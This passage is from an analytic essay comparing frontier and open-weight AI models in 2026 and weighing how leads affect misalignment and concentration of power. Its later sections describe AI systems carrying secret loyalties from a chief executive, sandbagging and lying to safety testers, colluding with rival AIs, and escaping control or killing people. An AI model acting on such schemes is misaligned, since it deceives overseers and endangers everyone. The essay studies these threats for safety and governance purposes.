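May 2026 was also too early for an acceleration to have had much effect on the lag. METR looked for a change of pace after October 2025, and in spring 2026 open-weight models were still catching up with models from about that time. An acceleration would have affected the gap in points sooner. If only the leaders had sped up 1.7-fold in October 2025, they would have gained an extra 0.8 points a month, or about 4 points by the middle of Epoch AI's measuring period, and the gap would have averaged about 11 points. Epoch AI measured 8, with an interval from 7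 to 11, so an acceleration of that size looks unlikely but not impossible.

Much longer leads existed before AI did much of the research. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and DeepSeek-V2 became the first open-weight model to match it on Epoch AI's index about 14 months later. GPT-4 also holds the record for time at the top of the index (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Yet for a while in 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model. A one-month change in the average is small compared with these swings.

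### Cyber skills and private tests

Later estimates of the lag are longer, but they cover narrower skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

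The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The institute gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The institute also had models attack simulated company networks on their own. In one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

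AISI gives the network tests less weight because it has only a few. But if the longer lag on long tasks is real, open-weight models may be further behind in AI research than general indexes suggest, because research also takes many steps that depend on one another.

The institute's estimate shows that by June open-weight models had matched closed models from November to February. But in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute had ever seen, and the institute warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. Open-weight models could therefore be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cyber tasks when it came out, but "significantly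 less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

The choice of test can change which model comes out ahead. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws, but trailed both at writing programs that exploit them. Epoch AI and the institute used different tests on different Chinese models, so the change in the estimated lag from "four to seven months" to "six to seven" does not show that the lag grew between June and October.

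Public tests probably overstate how capable open-weight models are. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions stay secret. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, revised its Intelligence Index so that 60% of the score came from tests with private questions or withheld answers. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12.

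Even that figure understated how far open models trailed, because it relied on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet available. The best downloadable models scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader and below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

Besides making tests private, Artificial Analysis added a set of scientific research tasks, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra 63%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the tests kept from the old index, Kimi K3.1 Pro came first of all the models. The revision widened the measured gap by 9 points without any model getting better or worse. Open-weight models had probably been further behind all along than the old index suggested, at least in science. To find out whether they are falling further behind, someone would have to run the same private tests on older models too.

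### First place among the closed laboratories

The closed laboratories took turns leading the Artificial Analysis index in 2026. The Decoder covered four of the changes in the lead in *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* and *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. The later scores come from Artificial Analysis's own publications, including *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and its page on *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

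| Date in 2026 | First place | Best model from another developer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), 50 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic), 49 | 1 point |
| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google), 57 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), 53 | 4 points |
| June | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), 65 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), about 60 | 5 points |
| Summer | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic), 61 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), 59 | 2 points |
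| October 27 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 58 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 57 | 1 point |
| October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 59 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 58 | 1 point |
| November 18 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), between 61 and 65 | at most 4 points |

Only scores in the same row are comparable. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka warns that scores from different versions of the index may differ because the tests changed as well as the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 57 in February and 30 on the harder version in use by September.

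Anthropic held first place on most of these dates from June onwards, which fits METR's finding that the company had sped up. But its lead shrank from about 5 points in June to 1 in late October, and it then lost first place for almost two weeks.

Google's return was the sharpest reversal. At the start of September, Claude Fable 5.1 was first with 66 points, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026). Google's best model was tenth. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that the flagship Google had promised for June had still not appeared, and that Meta's AI chief had mocked the company online, writing "gemini who?" Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model drew level with GPT-6 Astra on September 30. Google moved into first place four weeks later.

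By November 18 Google was third again. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives Neon, Google's fourth model in seven weeks, a score of 61, which is 4 points below Fable 5.2. No model had scored as high as 61 before Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 on November 9, so Google's calendar lag was nine days. Without a better model from Google, that lag would grow by a day every day, even if Anthropic released nothing either.

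Part of the 4-point gap reflects how much computation each model used. Artificial Analysis runs many models at their highest effort setting, and Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task, about four times as much as Neon. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much. For a laboratory that runs thousands of AI researchers, performance per chip matters, and Google may not have been behind by that measure. In a separate index for coding agents, Neon scored 59 and Fable 5.2 scored 58, and Neon cost less than half as much per task. Prices are only a rough guide to computation, though, because they also depend on each company's profit margin.

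### A twofold gap and a same-day tie

Anthropic's lead looked much larger on long, difficult work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

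Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes a similar pattern in use, finding Fable 5.2 hardly better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes but worth having for very hard or very long tasks. That would explain how a model could lead by only a few points on a general index and still complete twice as many freelance projects. If research resembles those projects more than the average benchmark question, a modest lead on the index could mean a substantial lead in the work that matters for self-improvement.

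Even so, the twofold gap may have been only weeks old. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, on sale in late October, did no better than GPT-6 Astra. The two companies were level on this test until Fable 5.2 appeared, unless an earlier Claude model had already passed 21%.

OpenAI would need nearly seven months to gain the 20 points required to reach 41.3% if the best score keeps rising by about 3 points a month, its average over the previous year. It would need only three months if the score instead doubles about every three months, which also fits the scores at the start and end of that year. It may have needed less time than that, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Anthropic published the comparison.

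Two weeks later, the companies tied on a far harder problem. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. It says that as a table of numbers grows, computing one quantity from it, the permanent, takes vastly more additions and multiplications than computing a similar-looking quantity, the determinant. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions that a computer can check.

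On this measure, the public lag between the two companies was less than a day, which makes it hard to believe that either had an AI mathematician months ahead of the other's. But one company may have found its proof weeks earlier and published when it heard that the other was about to. OpenAI's AI could also have found its proof more easily once Anthropic had shown that one existed, in which case OpenAI was behind but caught up very quickly.

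A proof is also a pass-or-fail test, so two AI systems that both pass may still differ greatly in capability. Measuring the gap between the companies' systems would require knowing how much computation and human help each proof took, and how many other hard problems each system had tried and failed to solve.

### What the companies keep back

All these comparisons depend on what developers choose to release. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that outsiders could not test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. Even Fable 5 was hard to measure, because its safeguards routed about 8% of the tasks to Opus 4.8 when Artificial Analysis tested it. An evaluator could count these tasks as failures or let Opus 4.8 answer them, but then the score would reflect both models' performance.

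Because some models are unreleased, the public lead can be smaller or larger than the real one. Google drew level with OpenAI four weeks after ranking tenth, which is surely too little time to build a frontier model from scratch. It had probably been training Gemini 4 for months, so its true lag in early September was much shorter than its ranking suggested. Argon and Carbon were open only to selected users at first, so an index that counted only models on general sale would have put Google's return later.

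Public scores mislead most when laboratories hold back their models for different lengths of time, and the company whose unreleased model speeds up its research most has the most to gain from secrecy. METR saw scores for Anthropic's unreleased models but had no matching data from OpenAI or Google. The record is therefore strong evidence against a runaway lead among released models but only weak evidence against one inside a company. It is still some evidence against a private lead, because no company stayed in first place all year, and a company that was a year ahead in private could have done so by releasing a slightly older model.

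### What partial automation can reveal

The record also comes from a period when people still did much of the research. A difference between two developers that hardly matters at that stage could matter a great deal later. Suppose AI does its share of the work almost instantly, and the leader has always automated ten percentage points more of its work than its rival. Amdahl's law then gives these speeds:

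| Work automated by the leader | Work automated by the rival | Leader's speed-up | Rival's speed-up | Leader's pace compared with the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 1.7 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 70% | 5 times | 3.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 95% | 85% | 20 times | 6.7 times | 3 times |
| 99% | 89% | 100 times | 9 times | 11 times |

Anthropic's estimated speed-up would put it roughly in the top row in 2026. A 20% difference in pace would barely show in a year of public scores, because tests change and companies release models on different schedules. Near full automation, the same ten-point lead would let the leader move eleven times as fast. A chip shortage would keep real speeds well below those in the bottom rows, and the rival would eventually reach each row. Even so, two developers could appear level for years before a gap opened within months.

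The record also does not show whether *r*, the returns to software research, is above 1, because a speed-up of less than twofold over about a year is too little evidence.

The record of 2025 and 2026 is more informative about copying. No company kept a method from its rivals for long, and one that had dropped to tenth place could be first eight weeks later. But the leaders in those years sold their best or nearly best models to the public and employed thousands of people who knew how those models worked. A leader with fully automated research could do without the employees and, if it could afford to, the customers.

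## What each outcome implies for misalignment and for concentration of power

A company's employees and customers can carry its methods to rivals, but they can also refuse to cooperate with its leaders. An engineer can resign or talk to the press, and a customer can buy from someone else. A developer whose AI did all the research could do without the engineers and, for a while, without the customers. Its lead would be more secure, and fewer people could restrain it.

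Moving from close competition to a large lead only partly trades the risk of misalignment for the risk of concentrated power. A developer far ahead has more time to make its AI safe, but it may waste that time or use the AI to take power. Close competition leaves less time for safety and makes it harder for any company to take power, though competitors may be unable to stop someone who already commands an army.

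### Taking power without helpers

Seizing power has always required soldiers to hold the streets and officials to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained President Gorbachev could not get elite troops to storm the Russian parliament building, and their coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove the need for human helpers, so that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy.

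A ruler or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. They would not need to automate the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other units stayed in their barracks.

The chief executive of an AI company could instead build hidden loyalties into its models. If the company supplied the software for military drones, the drones could pass every test the army sets and later act on a secret instruction from the chief executive. If each model helps to train the next, it could pass the loyalty on without anyone adding it again.

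A few people could also keep exclusive access to the best AI for designing weapons, breaking into computers, planning and persuading people. They could then build up their power until nobody could stop them.

Someone with open authority over an AI can use that authority to gain hidden control. *AI 2027* gives the example of a company whose rules require its AI to follow the chief executive's orders. The chief executive orders it to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that order would probably not be illegal.

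A large lead matters more for some of these routes than for others. Replacing soldiers only takes AI that is good enough, which several companies might sell, but exclusive access requires a lead by definition. If rivals were six months behind and research ran at four times its old pace, the leader's best model would be ahead by what used to be two years of progress. Whoever controlled it could use it to look for security flaws that nobody else's AI could find and fix. Hidden loyalties would also be harder to detect, because outside auditors would have to inspect the leader's model with weaker tools.

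Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers share their best systems with several independent groups, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. A government could not follow that advice if only one company made AI good enough for those uses.

However, an AI company has no army, and its data centres are on land that a government controls. When the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026, Anthropic complied. A company that wanted to take power would have to act before the government noticed, or have the government on its side. A partnership between them may be the greater danger, because an administration that took control of the sole leading company would have both the best AI and the army.

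Developers could train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. *AI 2027* also suggests that companies let people use the most powerful capabilities only while many other people, with their own AI systems, monitor that use. Both measures would remove much of the danger, but only if someone outside the company could check that it had adopted them.

### A lead as time for safety

The main safety argument for a large lead is that the leader can stop and check its models without losing first place. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its rival and research at both companies runs at four times the old pace. On the index from the earlier examples, each gains 8 points a month instead of 2, so the leader is 48 points ahead. If it finds signs that its newest model is deceiving its testers and stops improving its models for three months to investigate, the rival gains 24 points. When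 the leader resumes, it is still 24 points, or three months, ahead.

The leader has also given up 24 points of its own, a year's progress at the old pace. The faster research runs, the more progress a pause of the same length costs. This table measures everything in progress at the old pace:

| Research speed-up at both companies | Lead before a three-month pause | Progress given up | Lead after the pause |
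|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 4 times | 2 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 25 times | 12.5 years | 6.25 years | 6.25 years |

The pause uses up half the lead in every row. But executives who would accept losing three months of progress might balk at losing six years' worth, even though the rival would be no closer to catching up.

A pause improves safety more if AI speeds up safety research too. If safety research also runs at four times its old speed, a three-month pause provides a year's worth of it. If it runs at only twice its old speed, perhaps because people have to check the results, the same pause provides six months' worth, and safety research starts to fall behind again when the pause ends. For safety research to keep up, the leader would have to stop improving its models about half the time. It would then advance at twice the old pace on average while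 its rival advanced at four times the old pace, so a six-month lead would last a year.

These figures assume that the rival does not rely on copying. If it does, the rival slows down as it runs out of things to copy, and the leader keeps more than half its lead. But the leader would lose more if it had to stop using the suspect model for its research. If its older, trusted model only doubles the pace, then after the pause the leader gains 4 points a month and the rival gains 8, so the rival catches up in another six months.

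The leader may not know how long it can pause without losing its lead, because it sees only the models its rivals release. It may also choose not to pause. In the 2026 version of its safety policy, Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the policy as a commitment to safety only when Anthropic is in the lead. On that reading, a six-month lead would make Anthropic more cautious, but the policy offers little protection while the lead changes every few weeks.

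A large lead also makes a failure harder to survive. If the leader's model is misaligned and hides it, there may be no other AI capable enough to expose it or to defend the computers it attacks. A model that does the company's research also helps to train its successor, so it could pass on its aims. Outside researchers cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, so fewer people would be looking for signs of trouble, and the leader would have no reason to use its lead to pause if nobody found any.

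### How AI 2027 spends the lead

In *AI 2027*, the leading company, OpenBrain, faces this decision with a two-month lead over the Chinese developer DeepCent. OpenBrain's model Agent-4 has made algorithmic progress about 50 times as fast as it would be without AI. Agent-4's aims differ from OpenBrain's, and it holds back the safety research that might reveal this. Researchers grow suspicious when adding random noise to copies of the model makes them better at some safety tasks, which suggests that the original had not been trying.

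In two months, Agent-4 would make as much algorithmic progress as used to take about eight years. OpenBrain's leaders still think they have no time to spare, because the evidence is circumstantial and a pause could put China ahead. The public learns about Agent-4 only when a whistleblower leaks a memo to the press. A committee of executives and officials then has to decide whether to slow down.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain continues developing its AI. The American government deploys the AI throughout the military and has it build robots at great speed, while the AI uses the race with China as an excuse to keep expanding its own role. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon. OpenBrain is ahead throughout but never uses its lead to find out whether its AI is safe.

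In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers, proves that Agent-4 has been lying, and shuts it down. It then trains a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. This model speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and the lead is gone within about two months.

OpenBrain recovers because the president has meanwhile shut down five American competitors' projects and sold OpenBrain most of their chips. This raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. With those chips, it slowly pulls ahead again and builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee.

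Besides taking time, the slowdown concentrates power. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials ends up controlling the world's most powerful AI, and the American companies that could have competed with it no longer do. Committee members can read one another's conversations with the AI, which stops any of them from using it to plot against the rest but does not protect people outside the committee. The committee happens to use its power fairly well. Kokotajlo and his co-authors do not recommend either ending, although they think slowing down was the better choice.

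*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, recommends a scenario in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and to verify each other's compliance. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 in this scenario, after a cautious decade of work on making AI safe and spreading its power widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes a description of several companies in several countries "scaling slowly and safely". Because everyone slows down in this scenario, nobody needs a lead in order to be careful.

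Such a deal would be easier to enforce if compute limits research. *AI 2027* estimates that a hidden data centre with 5% of a country's former compute could do research only about 5% as fast as the country did before. If better software alone could drive an intelligence explosion, a small hidden data centre would be much more dangerous.

### More competitors, more accidents

In a close field, a developer that pauses alone gets overtaken. If its nearest rival is one month behind, a three-month pause leaves the rival two months ahead. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced in September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic. He said both companies focused more on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety (Fortune, 2026).

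Competition could also improve safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. He warns, though, that commercial incentives can push them the other way. A race to the top should work best for faults customers can see. They will notice an AI agent that deletes their files, but not one that behaves well only because it detects that it is being monitored.

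Safety efforts also vary widely between developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. In a close field, the least careful developer may be only a few months from building the same systems as the most careful one.

More developers at the frontier means more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance of building an AI that escapes its control. If the escapes are independent, the chance of at least one is 23%. But the other four developers would have AI of similar ability, which might help them contain it. If they contained four out of five escapes, the chance of an uncontained escape would be 5%, the same as for a lone developer whose AI nobody could contain. If competitive pressure doubled each developer's risk to 10%, they would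 have to contain nine out of ten escapes to keep that chance at 5%.

Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the failures would probably not be independent. Developers use similar training methods and copy from one another, so a flaw that one developer misses may be in all five models. There would then be fewer separate accidents, but no developer would have a sound AI to contain them.

Misaligned AI systems might also make deals with other AI systems. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, DeepCent's misaligned model secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. The American AI accepts, and the two AIs draft a public peace treaty. Under the treaty, both countries replace their chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, which will also enforce the secret deal. Several powerful AI systems are therefore a safeguard only if enough of them are aligned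 with the people they work for.

Close competition is a better safeguard against a company that wants power, because no company has exclusive access to a capability for long, and an auditor can use one company's AI to look for hidden loyalties in another's.

Having several companies at the frontier is less of a safeguard against a government. A ruler who wants obedient AI for the police can go to a second company if the first refuses, and the second may agree because it expects that a third otherwise would. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their AI, but gradually dropped those bans between 2024 and 2026. These reversals suggest that company policies are a weak barrier, although working for an army is very different from helping with a coup. A ruler could also take an open-weight model and train it to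 be loyal without asking any company.

### Whether a few leaders would check one another

Suppose three American companies are level with one another and a year ahead of everyone else. If one of them paused alone, it would fall behind the other two. But if all three paused for six months, they would still be ahead of the rest by six months. Three companies can also agree on a pause more easily than ten can.

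Rivalry among the three companies would provide some protection against a seizure of power. A government could buy its most important systems from all three, as *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends, and use one company's AI to inspect another's. Each company would have a reason to report a competitor that was training hidden loyalties into its models. Employees who objected to what their company was doing could move to one of the others, at least while companies still wanted human researchers.

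The danger is that the three companies might collude. Executives who meet to agree on a slowdown could use the same meeting to agree on prices, who gets access to their best models, or which laws to oppose. Competition law restricts such agreements, but it could also hinder a slowdown, which is also an agreement between competitors. Two of the companies could also work together against the third.

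A conspiracy among the companies to share power would face some of the same obstacles as a slowdown. In either case, each company has to trust that the others are not secretly building better AI so that they can break the agreement later. Inspections of data centres could provide that trust, but if only the companies carried them out, the inspections would make it easier to keep a secret bargain as well as a public one. Outside inspectors could check that research had slowed without helping the companies share power.

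In *AI 2027*, rival American companies merge their projects. The heads of the five trailing companies accept the loss of their own projects in return for concessions, including a role in the merged one. They then have an interest in keeping power within the group. A real government might also find a merger attractive, because a single project is easier to supervise and gets more out of scarce chips.

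Even without a merger, three evenly matched companies might not stay that way. Near full automation, a company that has automated slightly more of its research than the others could pull ahead of them, as in the earlier calculation with Amdahl's law.

### The dispute over slowing down in 2026

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and that progress would still seem fast after a slowdown. In the same essay, he asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips to China and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.

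These two requests fit together because chip controls would lengthen the American companies' collective lead, and a slower pace would use some of that lead for safety. The plan would work only if the companies slowed down together and the controls held China back enough to give them time.

China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wants to dominate AI technology. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) also reports an objection from Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, who said Amodei accepted that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. The objection has some force, because a country that expects to be kept behind has little reason to help. But Amodei's critics in China also have an interest in ending the chip controls.

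The American government did not want to slow down either. Four days before the essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China "were to pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, like Amodei, wanted the two countries to pace AI development, according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026). But *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had "flatly rejected" the industry's calls, citing the race with China, although Bessent was open to discussing shared risks.

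Those discussions led to a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, which Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on when they met in September. This was a much smaller step than a slowdown. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, Bessent said the two countries also expected to share good practice in testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Alerts might help one country avoid an accident that the other has already had, but they do not give either side more time to test its models.

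Anthropic continued to release stronger models after Amodei's essay. In its 2026 safety policy, it had also dropped a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Anthropic argues that pausing alone would leave the frontier to less careful developers. With rivals only weeks behind, a lone pause would do little to slow the frontier. But any developer that believes it is more careful than the others can use this argument, and if they all do, nobody slows down. Anthropic's own progress also puts pressure on its rivals. Its argument would be stronger if it stated in advance how large a lead it would need to pause and what it would do with the time.

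A law that applied to every developer would remove the penalty for pausing alone. In November, Amodei proposed principles for such legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. But an American law would not bind Chinese developers. On December 6, Amodei said the American industry should not pause unless China did too. He thought the chances of that were "very low", but added "we should try" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026).

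### How one seizure of power could lead to another

The three outcomes compare as follows:

| Outcome | Misalignment risk | Power-concentration risk |
|---|---|---|
| One developer far ahead | It has time to test its models, but nobody may be able to contain a failure | Only the government can restrain it, and the government may be the one seeking power |
| A few developers ahead together | They have time if they all slow down | They restrain one another unless they merge or collude |
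| Close field | Nobody has much time, but rivals may be able to contain a failure | No company dominates, but a ruler can look for a willing supplier |

On these arguments, a few developers sharing the lead looks like the safest arrangement, provided they slow down and outsiders can inspect them. It may also be the least stable, since the companies could merge or one could pull ahead of the others.

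The two risks are also connected, because someone who uses AI to seize power has to give it the jobs that soldiers and officials used to do, and has to remove anyone who might interfere. If the AI turns out to have aims of its own, it will already control the weapons, and nobody will be left to stop it. *AI 2027*'s race ending follows this pattern, except that the government gives the AI power in order to beat China rather than to stage a coup.

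A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* similarly argues that a coup would mostly replace futures in which nobody takes over, because people who attempt a coup with AI would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself. The participant was responding to another reader's suggestion that a takeover by people reduces the chance of a takeover by AI as much as it reduces the chance of no takeover.

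The same participant acknowledges that if an AI took over a country on someone's orders and then handed that person the power, this would be some evidence that it was following instructions. But the evidence would come only after the coup, and an AI that planned to take power later might also obey at first.

Several safeguards would reduce both risks. A model with a hidden loyalty looks much like a misaligned one, since each appears to serve one aim while pursuing another. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's switch to a model whose reasoning people can read makes it easier to catch a misaligned AI and harder for an executive to install a secretly loyal one. Outside testing of unreleased models and protection for whistleblowers would also help with both.

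Other measures reduce one risk but increase the other. If a developer gave copies of its best model to ten independent groups, nobody could monopolise it, but thieves would have ten more places to steal it from and any group might use it carelessly. Putting all the leading developers into one project would make theft and careless use less likely but monopoly easier. A developer could avoid part of this conflict by letting outside groups test and use the model while keeping the weights under guard. The groups would have the same AI as the company's leaders, but only for as long as the company allowed it.
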